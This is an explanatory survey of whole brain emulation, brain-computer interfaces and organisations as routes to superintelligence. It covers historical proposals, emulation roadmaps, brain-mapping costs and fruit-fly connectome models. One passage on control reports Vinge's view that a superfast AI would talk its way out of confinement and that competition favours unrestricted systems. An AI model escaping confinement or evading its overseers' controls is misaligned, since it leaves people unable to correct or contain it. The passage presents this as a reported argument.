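# Whole brain emulation, neural interfaces and human organisations as routes to advanced intelligence

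## How people and machines might combine, and what to compare them with

Whole brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces and human organisations are three proposed routes to intelligence greater than any single person's. All three keep human beings as part of the system. Emulation uses a person's brain as the pattern for software, an interface connects a living brain to a computer, and an organisation combines the work of many people. Most work on advanced intelligence instead aims at software that neither copies a particular brain nor depends on a human mind as a working part. This approach is advancing fast, so anyone who proposes merging people and machines has to show what the merger offers that software alone would not.

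A neuron is a cell that carries signals, and the human brain has tens of billions of them. The signal is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike in one cell makes the other more or less likely to produce a spike. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses that join them, but it does not show what the cells are doing at any given moment. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from a living brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Anyone who wants to run a brain as software has to say how much computing speed that would take, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is roughly the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine performs each second.

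### From symbiosis to intelligence amplification

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. He hoped that brains and computers would come to depend on each other as closely, and he had some informal evidence that they should, from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He saw the answer within seconds once he had the graphs, but he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a comparable form.

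Licklider admitted that this was a sample of one, but the division of labour he drew from it has lasted. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare cases that nobody had written a program for, while computers would do the routine work between decisions. He distinguished this partnership from tools that merely extend an arm or an eye, and from automated systems in which people stay on to do whatever the engineers failed to automate, although a partnership can become such a system without anyone deciding that it should.

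Licklider did not expect the symbiosis between people and computers to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he conceded that they would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. Every later proposal to merge people with machines must likewise either be ready before machines can do most thinking alone or offer something that is still valuable afterwards.

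Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) proposed a different target for improvement, a trained human being together with four kinds of aid: artifacts (physical tools, including computers), language, methods of working, and training in all of these. He gave the example of an architect who tries out a hillside building on a screen and learns from the computer that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer helps without making the architect any cleverer, and Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness anyway. He saw no reason why a concerted effort could not bring gains like those in travel since the days of horseback and sailboat. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and use them to get the next ones.

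Earlier proposals aimed to help people work better, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) considered how to create superhuman minds. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He suggested allowing teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool.

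Even if evolution has solved the hard problems, an engineer who wants to build on its solutions still has to understand them. Vinge's own remarks on implants show this difficulty with the argument. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a tap into the optic nerve might carry about a million. But adding a fast connection to the brain's existing ones was, he wrote, a vastly harder problem, and a grid of receivers stuck into the brain would not solve it. Vinge acknowledged how little anyone knew. By his account, some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

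### Bostrom's five paths

The usual classification of routes to superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists his five paths to it: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

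The first route is purely artificial. Programmers might work from mathematical principles, rely on brute computing force, or build what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's design principles without copying any particular brain. He also considered rerunning evolution inside a computer, but by a quick calculation, this would be out of reach for a century.

Whole brain emulation means software that reproduces a brain's causal workings at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves as the brain does and for the same reasons, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom's article in The Conversation, describes the procedure. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections, and programmers would add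 models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large enough computer. Bostrom thought this would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Anders Sandberg and others had set out the requirements in a 2008 roadmap. Bostrom also expected the research to contribute to neuromorphic AI, a competing route, before it produced a good copy of a person.

Among the paths that keep living people in the system, he was sceptical about brain-computer interfaces, mainly because surgery is dangerous and healthy people can already use a computer with their eyes and hands. He was more open to networks and organisations, since better communication and incentives have made groups more capable before. *SRG 4*, the same reading group's notes on the rest of the chapter, records one participant's argument that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit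 to its intelligence. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Any claim about a combined system should be tested against that objection by removing the people and measuring how much worse the system performs.

Biological cognition, the route that improves human brains through nutrition, drugs and genetics, does not combine people with machines, so this comparison excludes it. The genetic methods include repeated selection among embryos and removal of the small harmful mutations that every human genome carries. A person enhanced in any of these ways still thinks with one biological brain, which has not been copied or connected to anything. Enhancement is still relevant to the timetable. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. He favoured enhancement all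 the same, because he wanted more competent people in charge of the transition.

Bostrom argued that having several possible paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. But *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams based on his book, shows only artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation leading to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement may reach a weak form, interfaces probably fall short, and organisations appear chiefly as a help to the two digital paths.

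### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind can exceed a human one, and the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference has an entry on each. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind does, only much faster. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) describes a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and qualitatively much more intelligent.

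*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's plainest example of speed, an emulation running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at the first speed is equivalent to about four and a half years without sleep, and eight hours at the second is equivalent to a little over nine hundred years.

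Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge called a human mind that was only faster "weak superhumanity" and compared it to a speeded-up dog, which he doubted would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of its own time. The comparison is a weaker objection to emulation than it looks, because people, unlike dogs, write things down, build tools and improve their methods. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on the next chapter, reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one.

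The same notes suggest that a sufficiently fast single mind can do whatever a collective can, without the overhead of communication. Groups also do not obviously become more capable as they grow. One commenter there counted significant advances in science and technology from several lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists rose. He blamed organisation, arguing that nobody can read so much work or fund it sensibly. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. This is one person's count and does not show which explanation is right, but either would limit what a collective gains from more members.

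The three mergers could lead to different forms of superintelligence. An emulation offers speed first, and also numbers, because software is easy to copy. Quality could follow if researchers learned to edit the copied brain. An interface can't speed up the human part, because the biological brain still runs at its old pace; at best it adds some new ability or ties several people into a tighter group. Organisations can yield only the collective form, and no existing one has done so. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations are the closest thing to it today, but notes that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. A purely artificial system could achieve all three forms.

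### Five questions and a yardstick

These proposals differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions: what would have to be invented first, when it could work, what a unit of thinking costs, how far the result exceeds an unaided person, and who controls it. Licklider considered cost. He thought the computers of 1960 were too fast and too expensive to be reserved for one user, and wanted many people to share each machine. For software, the natural unit today is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The way to measure the gain over an unaided person depends on the case. For an implant, it could be the information conveyed per second after errors are subtracted, and for a group, its score on problems that its members also try alone.

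The same questions apply to the purely artificial route. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, gives a small indication of what that route can do. Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did the primary drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), while the human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. People still set the goals and judged the results, as Licklider proposed, but drafting a policy report is much more demanding than plotting graphs. This was in early 2026, and by December the developers of all three models had released stronger ones.

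Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. In the most recent large survey of researchers, conducted in 2023, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier.

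Nearly all of these estimates have moved earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, by the RAND team's account, expected arrival went from 50 years away to five, counted from 2025. Agreement between methods makes the estimates more credible, but less than it might, because forecasters read one another and the field has almost no settled predictions for checking their records. Framing the same question differently can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116.

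None of those dates is for superintelligence, so estimating when it might arrive takes a further assumption. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, makes a common one, that going beyond human level is likely to be much quicker than reaching it. Combined with the market estimates, that would put superintelligence in the 2030s. Vinge had said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and the most optimistic laboratory forecasts now fall within that period. On these dates, a merger that isn't possible until mid-century, roughly when Bostrom thought emulation technology might be ready, would come after superintelligence.

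Software also has advantages in training time, speed and size. Bostrom pointed out in the essay that each new copy of an artificial mind can start with everything its predecessors learned, whereas every human starts from nothing and takes decades to train. According to the reading group's notes on his book, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and don't have to fit inside a skull.

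The artificial route is weakest on control. Bostrom wanted the developers of the first human-level system to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it grew more capable, and he disliked brute force and neuromorphic designs because they could succeed without such understanding. Vinge doubted that either confinement or built-in rules would keep a system safe. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version. As of December 2026, developers still have no dependable way to ensure that a highly capable system does what they intend.

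That weakness is the best argument for keeping people inside the system. Vinge had hoped to make this argument but gave up. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one.

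## What it takes to emulate a human brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the first detailed plan for copying a brain into software. Their 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, held in 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reassessed the plan in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, after almost two decades of progress.

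The roadmap depends on the hypothesis that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a database of its parts and connections, and update rules that specify how each part changes from one moment to the next. If the brain combines ideas by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, for example, an accurate copy would show the same rhythm even if its builders didn't know it mattered. The work would then be mostly measurement, on a very large scale. According to the report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main barrier is now a shortage of good experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms.

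### What counts as an emulation

A simulation, unlike an emulation, only has to match outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may learn to write convincing new entries, but it does so by predicting words, and nothing in it corresponds to the diarist's neurons. There is little reason to expect the model to answer as the diarist would on a subject the diary didn't cover.

Sandberg and Bostrom gave a strict version of the distinction. A brain has a state x, which changes according to a rule f as inputs I arrive, and a function g turns the state into outputs O:

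x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a tiny initial difference then grows until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker standard, that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

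*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also defines levels of success. The first two cover a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them. The third is a model that shows basic brain activity such as sleep and waking. A fourth-level model has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, and a fifth-level model also keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular person. The paper leaves aside whether such a model would be conscious or would be the same person.

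The 2025 report has a more modest threshold. In its online edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation by five requirements:

- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- It follows an accurate map of the synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- It models each neuron at least as a point, which adds up its inputs and fires when they are strong enough.
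- It runs finely enough in time to show individual spikes.

"All" here means at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, although another version of the report requires only 90 per cent of the neurons. The five requirements don't include learning, so a program could meet them all and never remember anything new, in which case it would fail the roadmap's fourth level. For what he calls a faithful emulation, Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, also requires the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals, cells other than neurons, more detailed neurons and a virtual body. Schons led the work on the 2025 report, so its team uses more than one standard.

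### Recording living brains

Researchers start with living animals, because a dead brain does not show how its neurons respond to one another. Electrodes can time each spike to within a millisecond, but they record only hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. The main alternative is calcium imaging, in which researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. This method can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of its brain, but most recordings take only 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to pick out individual spikes.

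Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best attempts reach about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and, in worms that experimenters had immobilised, half of the roughly 300 neurons of *C. elegans*. Even an animal this small is hard to record while it moves. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and that its body twists into shapes no current algorithm can follow.

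For a human brain, Schons sets the target at 200 measurements a second from each of 86 billion neurons, or about 17 trillion a second. The largest optical recordings capture a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is nearly a million times too few measurements. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see single cells only in the top millimetre or so, and better cameras won't solve this. These recordings also rely on glowing proteins, which require genetic engineering. In one study of eight neurosurgery patients, dense electrode probes isolated 596 neurons in total, in recordings that typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

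Zanichelli and colleagues think that a complete recording of a human brain may never be possible. They propose starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons. Researchers would record and map the same individuals, learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the results to a human brain for which they have little more than a map. Even this requires more than passive recording, since two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. Experimenters can tell the difference with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light, by switching on one neuron and watching the rest.

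### Slicing and imaging

Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain. Technicians pump chemicals through it to stabilise its structure, then remove it and cut it into pieces. Slabs about a millimetre thick give reliable results, though smooth cuts become harder to make as brains get bigger. The images then have to show axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, which can be as thin as about 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). To follow the thinnest axons and identify synapses, researchers want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, that measure 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

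Electron microscopes, which use beams of electrons instead of light, have produced nearly all the existing connectomes. Their resolution is more than sufficient, but they image only a surface or a very thin section, so microscopists must cut or shave the tissue into layers no more than about 100 nanometres thick. The complete map of a fruit fly's brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The fastest machines split their beam into 91 and capture 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. At 200 million, twenty of them would need about four years to image a mouse brain. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The greyscale images show the shape of a synapse but very little about the proteins in it.

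Expansion microscopy, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes small features visible by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a slice in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the proteins so that the tissue can stretch, and add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction and pulls the molecules apart. Technicians can repeat the process with another gel. One protocol enlarges tissue about 24 times in four to five days, after which a standard light microscope can show features originally 15 nanometres across. Technicians can also add fluorescent antibodies to mark particular proteins.

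In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues showed that researchers can trace every neuron in a sample of expanded tissue. Their method, LICONN, resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. In mouse cortex and hippocampus, they traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy teams. They also labelled proteins on both sides of the synapse, as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are hard to image at scale with electron microscopes.

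LICONN is slow, however. The team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. A year contains enough hours for about 1,350 such runs, so one microscope that never stopped would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which makes some 900,000 microscope-years of work. The same calculation for other equipment gives very different totals:

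| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | about 6 mm³ | about 190,000 |
| LICONN on its 2025 microscope | about 1.3 mm³ | about 900,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | about 75 mm³ | about 16,000 |

The last row describes equipment that does not exist yet. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already collect voxels 56 times faster than LICONN's microscope did, but without the resolution that tracing needs. Combining light-sheet microscopy with LICONN looks feasible, since the LICONN team used a fairly inexpensive microscope and the chemistry doesn't depend on any particular one. Imaging a brain would still take a factory with 16,000 microscopes running for a year. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise imagine plants on the scale of computer chip factories.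 The estimate also assumes a single round of staining and imaging. If modellers need more molecular labels than one round can show, technicians must image the whole brain again for each extra round.

X-ray imaging is faster but less detailed. SYNAPSE, a collaboration among laboratories with powerful X-ray sources, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, imaging a whole human brain would take a little over two years. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres is fine enough to show cells and long fibres, but not individual synapses.

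Compression makes storage a smaller problem than the raw size of a brain scan suggests. At 10 nanometres per voxel, images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and one estimate put the world's digital storage capacity in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons. That would leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes, which would fill several large data centres.

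### Tracing and proofreading

Software first aligns neighbouring images and then works out which voxels belong to the same neuron. It can make a split error, breaking one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, joining two neurons into one. Even rare errors can do a lot of damage. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres, and if the software loses the axon in any one of them, it no longer links the synapses beyond that point to the correct neuron.

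People then look for the mistakes. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. The largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release contained only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

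Google Research released a tool called PATHFINDER in May 2025 to automate much of this checking. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already verified, to recognise how real neurons branch and curve. When the tracing software proposes to join two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks, and PATHFINDER rejects joins that score poorly. According to Schons, PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

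E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart with protein barcodes. Viruses carry the genes for a set of marker proteins into a living brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination of them. Technicians later expand the tissue and stain the proteins in different colours. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the section between them is missing.

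With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵ or about 34 million possible barcodes, so about 2,560 neurons in a human brain would share each one. Most of those neurons would be far apart, which makes the duplication less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons would have the same barcode as a cell they connect to, and position would help to distinguish many of those. Delivering the genes for the proteins is harder, because one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. Neurons must also make the proteins while they are alive, so anyone who wanted a barcoded scan of their own brain would need gene therapy first.

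The cost of mapping a brain has fallen about 165-fold per neuron in four decades. The first worm connectome, from 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for the whole animal. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* puts recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Reaching the human figure would take another 10,000-fold drop, and human neurons are much harder to trace than a fish's.

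Estimates for the mouse show how much depends on automation. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could cut this to about $100 million and five years. But an 80-fold reduction in Wellcome's proofreading costs would still leave $90 million to $260 million, so his figure depends on expansion and barcodes as well as PATHFINDER, and nobody has yet used either of those two techniques to map a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. Later in the same essay, Schons gives what seems a safer estimate, with the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions and only its successors in the tens of millions. He multiplies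 the mouse cost by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome.

### From a map to a working model

A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not what each connection does. Two synapses that look alike may act differently because they contain different receptors, the proteins that detect the sending cell's chemical signal. Researchers add molecular labels to tell such synapses apart. They have distinguished about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, and the LICONN team trained software to predict some labels from the tissue's shape, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed. No complete connectome has such labels yet, and Schons says a good model might need hundreds of them.

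Modellers then write equations for each neuron. The equations have adjustable parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell takes to recover after a spike, which the modellers tune until the digital neurons behave like recorded ones. Even a single neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and many different settings can produce similar behaviour.

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, ran into this difficulty. Its researchers modelled 4.2 million neurons from a rat's cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses, and the model's activity resembled recordings from living animals. But they had no connectome, so they generated the shapes of the neurons by computer, connected branches that passed close to one another, and pruned the connections until their density looked right. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, a match with some recordings cannot confirm that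 a model has the correct mechanisms.

The model also needs a body. A brain's signals move muscles, and each movement changes what the senses detect, so a brain model without this feedback loop soon receives inputs that no real brain would get. Researchers have closed the loop for a few small animals. Worm models crawl in simulated surroundings, and Liu and colleagues built a zebrafish model in 2024 whose robot version swims in real water. Fruit fly models reproduce some feeding and grooming circuits. Nobody has yet connected a rodent brain model to a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a demanding test for the body itself, which is to connect a real animal to it and see whether the animal can tell the difference.

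### What a scan leaves out

A scan does not directly measure how strongly one neuron affects another. The size of a synapse and its receptors give clues, but researchers don't know which measurements are enough to predict its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording from neurons in living animals and then mapping the receptors in the same cells. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond, are even harder to measure. They allow the same wiring to behave differently at different times. Brains use hundreds of these signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. A preserved brain could at best show their levels at one moment.

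The most serious omission is plasticity, the changes in synapses and wiring through which a brain learns. Engineers usually fix an artificial neural network's connections after training, but a brain learns while it works. Some synapses become stronger or weaker for a second or less after a burst of spikes. Others change over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

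Suppose programmers built an emulation in which every synapse kept the strength it had when the person died. It would still have the memories stored in the wiring, and it might follow a conversation briefly, because activity circulating among the neurons can carry information forward. Once that activity faded, the emulation would retain nothing of the conversation. If a visitor introduced herself in the morning and came back in the afternoon, her face and voice would set off signals in the same synapses at the same strengths, as if she had never been there. In the roadmap's notation, the strengths are part of the state x. A frozen model keeps that part constant, so it follows a different rule from the brain's, even if it seems lifelike at first.

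More scanning would not reveal the rules by which synapses change with experience, because a scan captures only one instant. To measure a rule directly, experimenters would have to examine the same synapses in an intact brain before and after an experience, and record the activity in between. The microscopes with enough resolution to map a whole circuit work on dead tissue, so they can't image the same synapse before and after. Experimenters can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but they stimulate them in ways that may not resemble normal life. Another option is to compare the brains of trained and untrained animals. But every animal's wiring is different even before training, so a fair comparison would take many connectomes, and even small volumes are too expensive to map repeatedly.

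Neuroscientists have approximate rules for how synapses change. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse typically becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Nobody knows whether such formulas stay accurate over weeks of ordinary experience. Sleep, stress and hormones all affect what people remember, and the simple formulas leave these out. An emulation with slightly wrong rules could start out much like the original person and gradually become someone else. But the rules probably vary much less between people than the wiring does, so researchers might need to work out most of them only once.

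### The dispute over detail

How much a project has to measure depends on how finely its model must represent each cell. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom frame this as a question of scale separation. Software that emulates an old computer tracks the bits in that computer's memory and ignores the underlying electric currents, because small variations in the currents don't affect the bits. A turbulent fluid has no such separation of scales. Small eddies alter large ones, so a model has to include everything. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain resembled the fluid.

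*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven possible levels of detail, from abstract modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changing synapses. Level 5 adds the ion channels and currents that produce the spikes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need levels 4 to 6, with scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought that at least the early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which would mean tracking the states and positions of protein complexes. John Fiala, who had introduced the scale, regarded level 4 as the minimum for capturing an individual and thought level 6 or deeper was probably necessary.

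This reflected the opinions of a few invited experts, and the disagreement continues. The minimal emulation described in the 2025 report needs only point neurons, which puts it at about level 4. Schons's faithful emulation, which divides neurons into compartments and includes interacting chemical signals, is closer to levels 5 and 6.

Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small details sometimes have large effects. Yet people think coherently even though their brains are noisy, which suggests that many details average out. The diversity of neurons may also make emulation difficult. As Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains, each neuron has its own configuration of ion channels, and if the variety had no limit, modellers could learn nothing about one neuron by measuring another. If neurons instead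 fall into types, as animals fall into species, modellers could study a few examples of each type and apply the results to the rest.

Linssen and Koene favour using functional tests to decide which details to keep (*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, 2025). Small animals are the obvious place to start. Researchers could build a detailed model of a fish or a fly, remove one feature at a time, and see when the model's behaviour stops matching the animal's. Muir reports that scientists could recreate a small animal's brain function within several years (*How far are we from a human brain simulation*, 2026). The results would not automatically apply to people. A chemical that makes no difference to a fly's feeding over a few seconds might matter a great deal to a human memory over ten years, and testing that would take a long time. Anyone who scans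 a human brain also has to choose which molecules to label beforehand, and may not be able to go back and label a protein that turns out to matter.

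## The fruit fly: what a complete wiring map can and cannot do

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a nervous system about the size of a poppy seed, yet it can walk, fly, court, fight and learn. Researchers have mapped nearly all of that nervous system and can switch many of its cell types on and off in living animals. This makes the fly the best available test of what modellers can do with little more than a wiring map.

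### The two maps

In October 2024, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published the first map of a whole adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses from one seven-day-old female. The project behind it, FlyWire, released its data in stages. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes an earlier snapshot with about 128,000 neurons, in which the brain's visual regions were about 80 per cent complete. The best-known model of the fly brain uses that snapshot.

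Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the map of a male fly in Cell on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. It also includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, joined to the brain by an intact neck. Researchers can therefore follow a signal from the eyes to the legs, whereas the 2024 map stops at the neck. A different team published a map of a female brain and nerve cord in Nature in June. Rachel Wilson, a member of that team, described the earlier maps as "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*.

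To make the male map, technicians cut the nervous system into 66 pieces. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres at a resolution of 8 nanometres (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025 preprint). Proofreading took about 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly half an hour per neuron, in line with Schons's estimate for flies.

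The map includes a much larger share of the fly's neurons than of their connections. Software found 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but only 42 per cent of them are on proofread neurons, compared with 94 per cent of the places that send signals. Both ends are on proofread neurons in 40.1 per cent of connections, or about 125 million, which is close to the published total. The rest involve fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. The missing connections may do little harm to a model that relies on relative connection strengths, provided the gaps are spread evenly.

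Maps of several flies also show how much individuals differ. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain either have no female counterpart or have a different form in females, and that 12 per cent show some difference in wiring. Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google Research point out in *A connectomics milestone* that researchers can also use the maps to start measuring ordinary variation between individuals, in regions that are alike in both sexes. Unlike a model of a typical fly, an emulation of a particular fly has to take that variation into account.

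### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the earlier FlyWire snapshot into a working model of 127,400 neurons. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a standard kind of point neuron whose accumulated input gradually leaks away. Each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming signal g, which change according to two equations:

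dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. T, which is 20 milliseconds, controls how quickly the voltage responds to a signal and leaks away afterwards. The signal itself fades faster, with τ at 5 milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, its effect arrives 1.8 milliseconds later and changes g by an amount w:

w = ± (number of synapses between the two neurons) × 0.275 millivolts

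A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts spikes, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds before it can respond again.

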